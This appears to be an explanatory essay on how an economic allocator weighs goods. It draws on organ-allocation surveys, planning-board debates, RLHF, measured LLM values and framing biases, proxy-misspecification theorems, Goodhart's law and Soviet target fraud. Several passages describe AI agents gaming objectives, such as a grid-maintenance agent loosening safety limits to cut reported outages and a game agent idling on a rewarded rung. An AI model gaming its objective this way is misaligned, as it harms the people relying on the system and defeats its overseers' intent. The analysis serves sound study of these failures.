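Under the existing policy, a patient expected to survive 100 days without a transplant would get the offer ahead of an otherwise identical patient expected to survive 99 days if the first patient was just over 1.2 miles closer to the donor hospital. It is hard to believe anyone chose this rate on purpose. The AHP answers imply rates more than 20 times as high, so the exercise was useful even if its exact figures were wrong.

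There are good reasons to doubt the exact figures. The committee's answers made one day on the waiting list worth 2.8 days after a transplant, while the community's made it worth only 0.9. The survey's wording may explain part of this gap. The survey defined survival after a transplant as survival within the first year, but many respondents wrote comments about living longer than that. Committee members said they had answered with one year in mind and would have answered differently about long-term survival.

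Fewer than 200 people took part in the community exercise, and only 57 were patients. Many of the patients lived around Washington, because a committee member from that area had encouraged them to join. UNOS staff said informed answers mattered more than a large sample. That is reasonable for questions about medicine, but a transplant surgeon has no special authority on whether a child should come before an adult. Some patients found the exercise stressful and felt they were playing God. They had to make the kind of comparison that Raz thought people might rightly refuse.

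One committee member found the exchange rates unsettling and said the answers would have been different if the questions had included numbers. In the AHP, people judge whether urgency matters more than placement efficiency without being told how many days or miles are involved, so their answers are a poor basis for a weighted sum. If the town council scores food from 0 to 190 tonnes and visits from 0 to 500, the resident's weights of 56% for food and 32% for visits make a tonne worth 4.6 visits, well above the 3.33 at which the allocator closes the clinic.

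UNOS had considered a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose between detailed cases, such as a sicker patient far away and a healthier one nearby. Its staff decided against it because they thought such experiments worked less well with patients. The committee instead used the AHP as a first draft. Members could try different weights in a software tool, see how the ranking of candidates changed, argue about each pair of attributes, and repeat the exercise.

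The policy that took effect in March 2023 gives 25% of the weight to medical urgency and 25% to survival after the transplant, now measured over five years. Being under 18 gets 20%, biology 15%, placement efficiency 10% and having been a living donor 5%. The survey influenced these weights, but setting them also took simulations and a lot of committee work. Valapour notes that OPTN can adjust each weight separately as the transplant community's values change.

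### Electing boards to choose among projects

Aaron Benanav, a social theorist who takes Neurath as a starting point, proposes an economy in which elected boards choose among investment projects by several criteria, such as sustainability, care and the quality of work (*Más allá del capitalismo—2*, 2025). The boards can discard dominated projects, but he thinks no algorithm can choose among the rest, so people have to vote instead of giving weights.

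Benanav's proposed economy would have two digital currencies. People would receive credits, partly as a basic income and partly as pay, and spend them on consumer goods. Firms would use points to pay for labour, materials and rent. No one could convert points into credits, and firms couldn't save points or use them to expand. Under capitalism, a firm that cuts costs can pay its owners more or grow, so cost-cutting takes priority over everything else. He wants to remove that incentive but keep markets, in which firms can still choose their suppliers and must stay within a budget.

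In the system Benanav proposes, firms that want to expand would submit proposals to an investment board for their sector, whose members would include technical experts and elected representatives of workers, consumers and affected communities. He told the journalist Jonas Elvander (2026), in *Yes, Let’s Talk About the Cookshops of the Future*, that a health board might have to choose between mental health care, preventive medicine and end-of-life care. A public database, which he first called the Data Matrix and now calls a common ledger, would forecast the effects of each option, but the board would decide. An allocator in this system could therefore prepare plans and estimate their consequences, but not choose one.

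Other socialists have proposed similar boards. In *Constructing a Socialist Investment Function*, the slides for a talk, Benanav (2025) compares his scheme to the economist Pat Devine's, but his relies less on negotiation and more on procedures that still work when people permanently disagree. In a later report, *Beyond capitalism*, Benanav (2026) argues that a country could adopt such a scheme gradually, through a series of reforms.

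Board members would see what they were giving up, which is an advantage over the AHP. But their votes would still imply trade-off rates, just as the town council's choice of a plan does. In Benanav's economy, a health board and a food board would have separate budgets, so whoever divided the points between the two sectors would largely decide between food and clinics. Like the two towns that chose different mixes of food and visits, the boards could also waste resources by applying different rates. For instance, the health board might spend 50 points to avoid a tonne of carbon emissions while the transport board turned down projects that would do it for 10. Benanav proposes coordinating committees for goals that cut across sectors, which could catch such cases if they compared the boards' rates.

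The technology critic Evgeny Morozov raised a different objection in *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter. He accepts that values can change in Benanav's system, but objects that citizens and cultural groups would form them outside production, with boards then weighing them and firms carrying them out. Morozov argues that this can't work for generative AI, because people discover what they want from it by using it. Nobody voted to make talking to chatbots part of everyday life, or settled in advance what it would mean for teaching and authorship. He would rather fund many AI projects run by cities, cooperatives and political movements, and let people work out their values as they go.

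In *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, published in The Ideas Letter, Benanav replies to Morozov that large experiments compete for resources too. A school can try out existing AI tools on its ordinary budget. But a custom system for a whole district might take 20 to 30 million points, and if the education board has 100 million a year, other projects will lose out. Somebody has to decide whether the system is worth that, and Benanav complains that Morozov never says who. He also argues that boards would choose between rival projects rather than fix a set of values first and then apply it, and that these choices would gradually both show and change what people cared about.

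In *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, Morozov replied that Benanav had misread him. His worry was that a value no longer feels like people's own when it reaches them through a chain of committees, not that the boards would stifle innovation. He added that efficiency would return through the firms as the economy's one master value. A firm that must balance its budget or lose its independence has to count the cost of everything it does, so it would end up pursuing even care and sustainability efficiently.

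Benanav has the better argument about scarcity. Morozov rejects Benanav's categories, such as the firm and efficiency, but offers no other way to divide the 100 million points. A clinic can be both efficient and caring, and one that wastes nurses' time treats fewer people. But the lung committee's experience supports Morozov on one point. At least one member understood their own answers only after seeing how many miles they were worth. People may likewise learn what they think of a plan only by living with it, so a board should expect to revise its early choices.

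### Learning rates from choices

Developers of AI systems often learn trade-offs from people's choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and the developers train a second model to predict those judgements and use its predictions as a reward. An allocator could learn the town's trade-off rate in a similar way. A common approach gives each plan a score u, and assumes that

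probability of choosing plan A over plan B = 1 / (1 + e^(u(B) − u(A)))

If two plans have equal scores, people choose each half the time, and a larger gap between the scores makes the choice more predictable. Let the score be aF + bV, where F is tonnes and V is visits. Suppose residents split evenly between 10 extra tonnes and 30 extra visits, and 73% of them prefer 10 extra tonnes to 20 extra visits. Then a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, so a tonne is worth 3 visits.

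But a divided town could give almost the same answers. If half the residents value a tonne at 2 visits and the other half at 6, they also split evenly on the first question. On the second, those who value a tonne at 6 visits all choose the food and the rest are indifferent, so about 75% choose it. The model's estimate would still be about 3 visits per tonne, a rate no resident holds. The council could detect this by asking residents to choose between 10 tonnes and 50 visits. The model predicts that 12% would choose the food, but in the divided town 50% would. More answers to the first two questions wouldn't help, because the problem is which questions the council asked.

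The answers may also depend on wording. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a small survey in which 15 people rated prompts from 1 to 100. The average rating moved by 17.7 points between two versions of a prompt with the same meaning. The survey included only two such pairs, and the shift was statistically significant for just one, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is. A model trained on past choices can also mistake something people chose as a means for something they wanted in itself.

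### Rates already inside language models

If the council doesn't supply a rate, an allocator built on a language model may use one that it picked up in training. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes a way to measure such rates. Researchers ask a model to choose between outcomes of the form "N units of X", and estimate from its choices how much utility it assigns to each. For each good they then fit a curve

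U(N) = a ln N + b

and find the quantities at which two goods have equal utility. Suppose a model's curve is ln N + 1.2 for tonnes of food and ln N for clinic visits. Then 10 tonnes have the same utility as 33 visits, because e^1.2 is 3.3. If the two curves have different values of a, the rate also depends on the quantity.

The researchers applied this method to human lives. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued lives in the United States significantly less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. Probably nobody asked for this ranking, and few people would defend it. But the result comes from forced choices between short phrases, and the logarithmic curve assumes that every doubling of the lives saved adds the same utility. Another curve could give quite different estimated rates. The model also might not apply these rates when planning a hospital's budget.

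Several experiments suggest that models' trade-off rates change with details that shouldn't matter. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked six models how much money they would accept on a user's behalf for an inconvenience such as waiting, with offers from €0.10 to €1,000. Switching the prompt from English to another language usually raised the amount, in some cases about a hundredfold. One Llama model, which hardly reacted to any other change, required between €1 and €10 in English but refused everything below €1,000 in Chinese. The pattern didn't clearly match differences in the cost of living.

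The order of the options matters too. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated willingness to pay from models' choices between two alternatives, then swapped the order of the alternatives. All the models showed some bias towards a position, and the bias in the smaller ones was so strong that the researchers couldn't fit their statistical model to the choices.

Asking every question in both orders and averaging the answers can hide a model's order bias. If a model always picks the first option, it will choose food half the time and visits half the time, and the average will look like perfect indifference. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) warns about this case and reports that translating 18 dilemmas into English changed the preferred answer in two to six of them, depending on the model. Some comparisons between models stayed the same after translation,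 such as which of two Anthropic models had weaker preferences. A council might therefore learn from such tests how models differ, even if it can't trust any one model's exact rate.

Wording can matter even more than order. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave models two logically equivalent wordings of a choice and collected 3,280 responses. The models chose one option 4.3% of the time with the first wording and 68.8% with the second. The experiment used one fixed pair of prompts, so other pairs might produce a smaller shift.

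*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested whether such shifts could be random variation. The researchers asked models for advice on high-stakes decisions, describing the same odds either as chances of gain or as chances of loss. The advice differed in 7% of comparisons when they repeated an identical question, and in 34% when they switched between the two descriptions. The effect ranged from 14.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 56.5% for GPT-4o mini. Newer models have since replaced both, but the gap between these two suggests that developers can reduce the problem.

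Even a small shift in the rate could change the town's decision. If a model's answers put a tonne at 3.2 visits when the question is about feeding people and at 3.5 when it is about preventing hunger, the clinic stays open under the first answer and closes under the second. The council can repeat the question in other words, in both orders and in every language its residents speak. If the answers fall on both sides of 3.33, the council doesn't have a usable rate from the model and will have to decide about the clinic itself.

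## What an optimiser does to whatever the objective omits

Suppose the council counts a tonne of food as 4 clinic visits, and the town has only the powered way of growing food. That rate covers two goods. The town also needs people to grease pumps, clear drains and replace worn cables, and their hours come out of the same 1,000. With m hours of maintenance a week, the limits are

4F + 2V + m ≤ 1,000 (labour hours)

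6F + V ≤ 900 (MWh)

If maintenance takes 100 hours, the best plan is 112.5 tonnes and 225 visits, which together count as 675 visits. If the objective omits maintenance, the allocator drops it and moves to 100 tonnes and 300 visits, which together count as 700. This gains 0.25 visits for each hour taken from maintenance, which is the shadow price of labour at this trade-off rate. The town therefore loses if an hour of maintenance is worth more than 0.25 visits.

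The loss may take a while to appear. Suppose each week without maintenance permanently reduces the power station's weekly output by 9 MWh, which lowers the best weekly score by 4.5. The weekly score drops below 675, the score with maintenance, in week 7, and the running total falls behind in week 13. By week 46 electricity is so scarce that the best plan contains no food.

A longer planning period would prevent most of this. An allocator that maximises food and visits over a whole year, and has data on how the station wears out, will schedule the repairs even though the objective omits them. It will still skip them in the last six weeks, because damage after the end of the year doesn't count. A longer period also won't protect omitted goods that no later output depends on, such as a playground or a quiet street.

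### Two theorems about incomplete objectives

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study this problem in a general model. A state of the world, s, is a list of L attributes, and each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ. People's utility U rises with every attribute. A resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so more of one leaves less room for the others. The designer gives the agent a proxy that rises with some attributes and ignores the rest. The agent then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

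By their Theorem 1, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound in any state where this process settles. If an omitted attribute were still above its bound, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The new state would be feasible and would score higher, so the process could not have settled.

This doesn't necessarily mean that people are worse off. If an hour of maintenance is worth only 0.1 visits, the town gains when the allocator cuts it to zero. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which people do lose. For every utility level u, the states with C(s) ≤ 0 and utility of at least u must form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and doesn't extend forever in any direction. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction either uses up the resources or brings utility below u.

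The theorem states that this condition holds exactly when the following is true. For any level u, any proxy of the kind described and any omitted attribute, optimisation ends with utility at or below u, provided the omitted attribute's lower bound is low enough. Compactness leads to harm because a continuous function has a maximum on a compact set. If the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact set, one of them has the highest proxy score in that set. But the agent can score higher by taking a little more from the omitted attribute, so the proxy's overall maximum must lie outside the set, where utility is below u.

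### Which assumptions a real economy meets

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns are enough for compactness, given some further conditions on U and C. If each extra unit of an attribute adds less utility for the resources it takes, gains in the proxy eventually stop being worth the resources they take. Most goods have diminishing returns. For example, the first hours of maintenance go to the pump that is about to fail, and the last ones to repainting a fence. Suppose m hours are worth 5√m visits in total. The hundredth hour is then worth 0.25 visits, so 100 hours is the best amount, and the town's true total is 675 + 50 = 725, compared with 700 under the allocator that omits maintenance.

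In practice, not everything competes for the same resources. If the council counted a tonne of wheat as 8 clinic visits, the town would grow 150 tonnes, close the clinic and leave 400 hours of labour idle. Maintenance could then use the idle labour without reducing the harvest, so the allocator would have no reason to cut it, but also no reason to schedule it. Specialised resources protect some omitted goods in the same way, since a planner can't get more wheat by moving surgeons to a farm. Labour, land and electricity offer much less protection because they have so many uses.

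Theorem 2 also requires that omitted attributes can fall very low. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives an example in which they can't. People care about the sum of happiness and beauty, neither of which can go below zero, and the proxy is happiness alone. Optimisation ends with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. A society that started with 3 of each loses, because its total falls from 6 to 4.25, but one that started with 2 of each gains slightly, from 4 to 4.25. Maintenance hours in the town can't go below zero either. How much this limit helps depends on whether people can live without the maintenance, as they can for a playground but not for a sewage works.

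Neth also objects that compactness fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. He rightly finds it implausible that harm requires there to be no such limit. When he gives the utility function in his example a lower limit, the proxy still leads to the same lopsided result. So for a finite town, Theorem 2 is a poor guide to how bad things will get, but the exchange in the proof of Theorem 1 still takes place.

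Finally, the model assumes that the agent reaches the maximum of the proxy. Human planners seldom did, which left room for things that no plan mentioned. A solver finds the town's maximum in a fraction of a second, so the assumption becomes more realistic as allocators improve.

### When a proxy does little harm

A designer can safely omit something if it never matters much. If maintenance is worth at most 10 visits under every feasible plan, the town loses at most 10 visits by leaving it out. But that limit has to hold for all feasible plans, including ones that nobody has tried. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an AI agent that controls two switches at a railway junction. The switches have four possible settings, one of which makes two trains crash. The agent's values match people's on the other three, but it rates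 the crash highest, so it chooses the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that a proxy can agree with people almost everywhere, to within any tolerance, and still have its maximum at the worst state. They prove only that such proxies exist, and they concede that the one in their proof isn't very natural.

Another safeguard, besides letting people update the proxy, is to keep the omitted attributes at their current levels. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the agent must leave them unchanged, and the proxy values the rest correctly, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the town, the rule would keep maintenance at 100 hours. The council can set this rule without knowing what an hour of maintenance is worth, but it must know that maintenance exists.

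Including every good in the objective rules out dominated plans, but the allocator can still choose a terrible plan if the trade-off rates are wrong. If the council credits an hour of maintenance with 0.2 visits, the allocator still schedules none. At 0.3 it schedules 400 hours, grows 150 tonnes of food and closes the clinic. Cross and colleagues prove a general version of this for proxies that rise with everything people care about. Some proxy of this kind leads to an outcome that people value at η or less if and only if some efficient outcome is that bad. In their example, a restaurant's AI has an objective that rises with both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction, yet it may sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

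Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a fixed objective must contain to be safe when a very capable agent pursues it. The designer must identify more than one safe outcome, because many will turn out to be unattainable. Their lower bound therefore grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of outcomes required. In their example, each outcome takes terabytes to describe, and the designer might need millions or billions of them. But the proof assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about the others, or at least about those outside its group. A council that likes 100 tonnes of food will probably like 101, so the bound is more worrying for strange outcomes than for ordinary differences in output.

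They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, optimising even an objective with very little information can improve on the starting policy if a penalty keeps the agent close enough to that policy. The town shows why moderation can help. If m hours of maintenance are worth 5√m visits and the town starts with 200 hours, its true total is about 721. As the allocator cuts maintenance, the total rises to 725 at 100 hours and then falls to 700 at zero. Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and earns reward for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and risks a far larger blackout. A less competent agent wouldn't create this risk because its software changes wouldn't be accepted.

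### Counting means as ends

After a few breakdowns, the council might decide to reward every hour of maintenance. But maintenance is mostly a means to later food and visits, and rewarding a means can go as badly as leaving it out of the objective.

Double counting is the simplest case. Suppose a village has 1,000 hours of labour and makes only bread. A tonne of grain takes 2 hours to grow. Milling that grain into 0.75 tonnes of flour takes 1 hour, and baking the flour into a tonne of bread takes 7 hours. A target that adds the tonnes of grain, flour and bread counts the material in each loaf three times.

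| Last stage of production | Grain | Flour | Bread | Total tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Milling | 333 | 250 | 0 | 583 |
| Baking | 100 | 75 | 100 | 275 |

An allocator that maximises this total mills all the grain and bakes nothing. If the objective counts only bread, the village gets 100 tonnes. Grain and flour still have shadow prices, because producing them uses labour that could have made bread. A tonne of grain is worth 0.2 tonnes of bread and a tonne of flour 0.4, but these values are results of the plan and shouldn't be included in the objective.

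The objective should assign a value to grain left in the barn at the end of the planning period. Otherwise the allocator will empty the barn, just as it will skip maintenance at the end of the year, because the benefits come after the period the objective covers. The objective should credit the grain only once, at the end. If it credits stored grain every week, the allocator can score well by hoarding it.

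*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly such an objective can fail. Its example has three states, which in the town could be waiting for a building site, building a clinic and opening it. The reward is 0 for waiting, −1 for each week of building, because of the noise and labour, and a large value M for an opening. Each week it waits, the town finds a site with probability ε. Once building starts, the allocator can finish and open the clinic the next week, or keep building. After an opening, the town goes back to waiting.

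Let M be 1,000 and ε be 0.01. An allocator that always finishes building averages about 9.8 a week, while one that starts and never finishes averages −1, the lowest possible.

The paper distinguishes a state's reward r from its value V\*. The value is the total amount by which later rewards can be expected to exceed the long-run average, if the agent follows the best policy from that state. A proxy r̂ conflates the two if

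c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV\*

for some c > 0, some k and some β above 0 and up to 1. The numbers c and k only rescale the proxy, and β is the degree of conflation. Here are the figures with β = 0.1, setting the value of waiting to 0:

| State | Reward r | Value V\* | Proxy r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Building | −1 | 979 | 97 |
| Opening | 1,000 | 990 | 999 |

A week of building a clinic has nearly the same value as opening it, because building comes just before opening. The proxy includes only a tenth of building's value, so an opening still earns ten times as many points as a week of building. But openings are rare, and the allocator can keep building indefinitely. It earns about 11 points a week if it always finishes and 97 if it never does, so it never opens the clinic. In this example, including any fraction β of building's value above about 0.011 has the same effect.

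Marklund and colleagues prove that for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, optimising the proxy selects the worst policy once M is large enough and ε small enough. M above 9/β² and ε below β/3 are sufficient. The theorem covers only this three-state example, and they leave a more general one to future work. They expect the problem wherever the best states are hard to revisit and some useful but unpleasant state is easy to stay in. Economies have many states of both kinds. For example, a town seldom opens a clinic but can keep a building site or a full warehouse for years.

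Learned objectives can contain the same error. People choosing between two courses of action consider where each would leave them, but a common learning method assumes they consider only what happens along the way. In the paper's model of such choices, if people compare single steps, the method learns V\* itself, up to a constant. Residents who prefer a week that ends with a half-built clinic would teach the allocator to value half-built clinics. Borja Ibarz and colleagues saw something similar in 2018 when they trained an agent on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

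Designers often reward progress on purpose, because an agent learns slowly if it earns nothing until the end. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that designers can do this without changing which policies are best, by rewarding changes in progress rather than its level. If the town credits 900 points when building starts and deducts them when building ends, an unfinished site earns nothing extra from week to week.

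### The four forms of Goodhart's law

*Embedded Agency* (2019) traces Goodhart's law to a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975 about using statistical patterns for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law and notes that they often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart arises from random error. Suppose farms' true yields average 5 tonnes per hectare with a variance of 1, and measurement error also has a variance of 1. If the allocator picks a farm because its measured yield is 8, the farm's expected yield is only 6.5, since a high reading is usually partly luck. A farm with a reading of 7 and an error variance of 0.25 is a slightly better choice, with an expected yield of 6.6. *Embedded Agency* describes this form as the easiest to deal with, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it.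 Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. Both are right, because the correction improves the forecast and sometimes the choice, but the measure remains inexact.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether heavy optimisation of a measure is useless or harmful depends on how often very large gaps occur between the measure and the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) describes a benign case, in which the goal and the gap both follow bell curves and the goal varies more. Stricter selection then keeps raising the goal, even though the measure hardly correlates with it among the top scorers. Physical accounts can easily be less benign, because a clerk who enters kilograms as tonnes inflates a figure a thousandfold. The highest yield recorded among 10,000 farms may well be such an error.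 If badly run farms also keep the worst records, choosing the highest figures will favour those farms.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches conditions in which an old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limit, so the usual link between measured speed and damage fails in the worst storms. Similarly, if the town's records cover only weeks with 80 to 120 hours of maintenance, they may show no link between maintenance and breakdowns, even if stopping maintenance entirely would cause more breakdowns.

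Causal Goodhart can occur even when the data are accurate. As long as the village bakes all its grain, every tonne of bread adds 2.75 tonnes to the combined total, and the total tracks bread perfectly. The allocator breaks this correlation when it stops the baking. Similarly, a planner who builds enough windmills in a windy place may slow the wind there. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that a correlation in past outcomes doesn't show that the policy that scores highest on the measure also does best on the goal. The paper adds that not every proxy becomes harmful, so designers need to test a measure under the choices it will guide.

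Adversarial Goodhart involves other people or agents with their own aims. In the usual example, which may be a legend, British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward. The numbers of dead and live cobras both rose. Soviet managers and AI agents provide better-documented cases.

### Whether a money objective escapes

Goodhart formulated his law about British monetary policy, so it isn't limited to objectives measured in tonnes and visits. Suppose the town sells a clinic visit for 1 coin and a tonne of food for 4. An allocator that maximises weekly revenue solves the same problem as before, and it drops any maintenance that nobody pays for.

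Money protects some things that a list of physical goals might omit. If a private owner might sell the power station, neglect lowers its price, so an owner whose objective includes that price has a reason to maintain the station until the sale. This works only if buyers can detect the wear. Owners of land or timber can also refuse to sell for less than they think it is worth, so market prices reflect many concerns that no single designer would have listed.

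However, nobody owns the air, so if the power station burns coal, it pays for the coal but not for the smoke that residents breathe. Cleaning the smoke takes labour and adds nothing to revenue, so by the reasoning of Theorem 1 the allocator leaves the smoke uncleaned. If the clinic has spare capacity, the smoke even raises revenue, because each resident who falls ill pays for a visit. An objective that simply counts clinic visits has the same fault, because illness raises the count.

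Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends online content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, so utility is highest at 5 of each, a total of 20. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective. If the other two attributes can't go below zero, the system maximises this objective by setting revenue and engagement to about 7.1 each and the other two to zero, which reduces utility to 14.1.

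Mises accepted that money leaves out health and beauty, but he relied on people to weigh those separately, as with the beauty of the waterfall in his example. An allocator that only maximises money skips that step. A government can account for the harm from a power station's smoke by charging the station for it. To set the charge, officials have to estimate how much illness the smoke causes and decide how much money each case should count for. A town that plans in kind has to make the same estimate and choose a rate too, but in clinic visits instead of money.

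## How people and AI agents game physical targets

Suppose the town opens a glassworks with 1,000 hours of labour a week. Melting a tonne of glass takes 5 hours, and rolling and cutting a square metre takes 0.05 hours, whatever the thickness. A square metre weighs 2.5 kg for each millimetre of thickness, and builders want panes 4 mm thick.

| Thickness of every pane | Square metres a week | Tonnes a week |
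|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 13,333 | 67 |
| 4 mm | 10,000 | 100 |
| 6 mm | 8,000 | 120 |

If the town rewards square metres, the works does best by making panes that are too thin. Rewarding tonnes leads it to make them too thick, and the town then gets a fifth fewer panes than it could have. Soviet planners ran into both problems with plate glass, according to Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017).

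Planners used such crude targets partly because there were so many products. The Soviet economy had 12 million identifiable goods, but the annual plan balanced supply and use for fewer than 30,000. Some of those were broad groups such as men's footwear, so a factory could meet its target with casual shoes while workers didn't have enough boots. Markevich and Gregory (2003), in *Soviet Planning Archives*, found that in the 1930s the Politburo, the party's top committee, dealt only with highly aggregated figures, such as the gross output of heavy industry. Apart from grain, it didn't normally set targets for particular products. The planning agency Gosplan had about 700 specialists to work out much of the rest, and the ministries fought to keep their plans as general as possible.

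### Documented cases and the giant nail

Targets in tonnes penalised any improvement that saved material. Time's *Pitfalls In the Planning* describes a chemical industry that wanted to replace corroding cast-iron pipes with plastic ones. Reportedly no factory would make them, because pipe quotas were in tonnes and plastic weighs less. A contributor to Skeptics Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, cites a book on Soviet planning for a similar case in Tambov, where a factory avoided making better chemical equipment because the new models were lighter.

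The factory's own figures may not show the waste. Weak cement costs less per tonne to make than strong cement, but builders need more of it. *Soviet Planning and Spatial Efficiency* reports that weak grades cost more per tonne of concrete, and much more once transport is included. A cement works with a target in tonnes has no reason to consider these extra costs. But the study also discusses pricing and the organisation of the industry as possible causes, so the targets may be only partly to blame.

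Planners often measured road transport in tonne-kilometres, the weight carried multiplied by the distance. This rewarded heavy loads and long routes, and lorries made useless journeys to meet the plan. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010), an archival study of false accounting, describes a transport depot that reported journeys it had not made in 1949 and 1950. Soviet leaders knew about such problems. In 1959 *Pravda* printed Khrushchev's complaints about chandeliers made heavy to meet targets in tonnes, and sofas made oversized because that was the easiest way to meet a target in roubles.

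The most famous example has much weaker evidence. In the usual version, a nail factory makes thousands of tiny nails when its target is the number of nails, and a few enormous ones when its target is their total weight. Contributors to Skeptics Stack Exchange traced the enormous nail to a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*, which one of them dates to 1954. In the cartoon, a worker asks who needs such a nail, and his boss replies that it doesn't matter, because they have fulfilled the plan at once.

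In 1957 *Newsweek* reported as fact a less absurd version of the nail story, in which a factory at Kuibyshev, on the Volga, made only small nails until planners switched its target to weight, and then made only large ones. The cartoon came first, so *Newsweek* may have repeated a joke, or the cartoonist may have exaggerated something real. None of the contributors produced a Soviet record of the factory. The pipes, chandeliers and lorries are better evidence, and they are enough to support the point without the nail story.

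### False reports

A manager who couldn't meet a target could falsely report that he had. Russians called the invented goods *pripiski*, or "add-ons". The incentive to lie was strong, because missing the monthly plan by one percentage point could cost a factory director a bonus worth 20% to 50% of his basic salary.

Emigrants had told Western researchers that small deceptions were common and large ones rare. Harrison checked this against two sets of once-secret records: summaries of 59 trials from 1946 and 1947, and 88 cases between 1943 and 1962 that party investigators considered proven. Where the records allow a calculation, the fraud covered an average of 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party's cases. Officials probably selected the more serious cases, so these averages don't describe a typical factory. But the cases do show that large frauds could last, since those in the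 party's records went on for seven or eight months on average.

Some managers only counted the next month's output early. In 1943 a tank factory in the Urals reported that it had met its August plan, but it didn't complete that plan until 15 September. At the end of September it still had 44% of that month's plan to make, yet it reported completing 100.3%. It then won third prize in a national competition, and the workers, who knew the truth, began to grumble.

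The best-known scandal over a physical target began in 1958, when Khrushchev launched a campaign to match American meat consumption per person. This meant raising deliveries from 8 million tonnes to more than 20 million in a few years. Aleksei Larionov, the party leader in Riazan province, promised spectacular increases and at first seemed to achieve them. Farms slaughtered their livestock, including horses. Officials counted the same meat several times as it circulated between provinces, and counted future deliveries as already made. Little of the promised meat reached consumers. Larionov shot himself, and the affair became public in January 1961.

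Other frauds exploited a ratio. A cotton farm in Uzbekistan planted undeclared land, which made its yield per hectare look higher than it was. Weighing the cotton would not have exposed the fraud, because the false figure was the area.

In the 1950s the economist Alec Nove proposed a "law of equal cheating", which holds that if managers exaggerate by about the same amount every year, growth figures can still be right even though the level of output is overstated. Harrison's party cases peak in wartime, in 1952 and in 1960, and the average fraud was larger in years with more cases. He thinks these were real waves of fraud and that the law is wrong. An allocator that learned from such reports couldn't correct them by subtracting a fixed percentage.

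### Fixed prices instead of tonnes

The Soviet Union also set targets in money, which lets us test whether physical units caused these distortions. *Prices, Planners, and Producers* (Harrison, 1998), a history of the "unchanged prices of 1926/27", explains that most quotas in industry, construction and transport were in roubles at these fixed plan prices. From 1928 to 1950 they were the common standard for setting plans and reporting results. Nobody bought or sold anything at these prices. Planners used them to add up unlike products without letting managers meet a target simply by raising prices.

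For old products this worked fairly well. Harrison compared small samples of them, about 30 products each, before and after a 1935 reform and found no significant upward drift. But products that had not existed in 1926/27 kept appearing, and each needed an invented 1926/27 price. The factory usually set that price itself, using the cost of its first small batches, which were expensive to make.

Suppose the town's glassworks takes 0.1 hours to make a square metre of ordinary 4 mm glass, which has a fixed price of 1 rouble. The works introduces a patterned pane. The first batch takes 0.3 hours per square metre, so its price is set at 3 roubles. With practice the time falls to 0.15 hours, but the price stays at 3. If the works now spends 1,000 hours making only patterned glass, it produces 6,667 square metres worth 20,000 roubles. In the same time it could have made 10,000 square metres of ordinary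 glass worth 10,000 roubles, so its measured output doubles while the town gets a third less glass.

A Soviet document from 1934 shows how large the effect could be. The "unchanged" prices of metal products were about 1.5 times American prices of 1926/27, but those of new products were at least four or five times the price of imports. In 1935 planners tried to fix this with a rule:

"unchanged" price of new product = its current price ÷ (current price of a similar product ÷ "unchanged" price of that similar product)

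Suppose a new machine costs 300 roubles, and a similar one cost 100 in 1926/27 and costs 200 now. The rule gives the new machine an "unchanged" price of 300 ÷ 2 = 150 roubles. But the factory chose the similar product, and if it picked one introduced in 1934 with an "unchanged" price of 190 and a current price of 200, the new machine's "unchanged" price came to 285. Planners also couldn't cut inflated prices later. They had decided that no revision should normally change a ministry's total by more than 1%, because larger changes would have contradicted growth figures the government had already published.

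Managers could exploit the fixed prices in simpler ways too. Some industries credited a factory with one average price for several grades, so the factory did best by making the lowest grade. Others concentrated on products whose prices were high relative to their costs. An allocator that maximises the value of output at fixed weights would do the same, and would find those products without being told.

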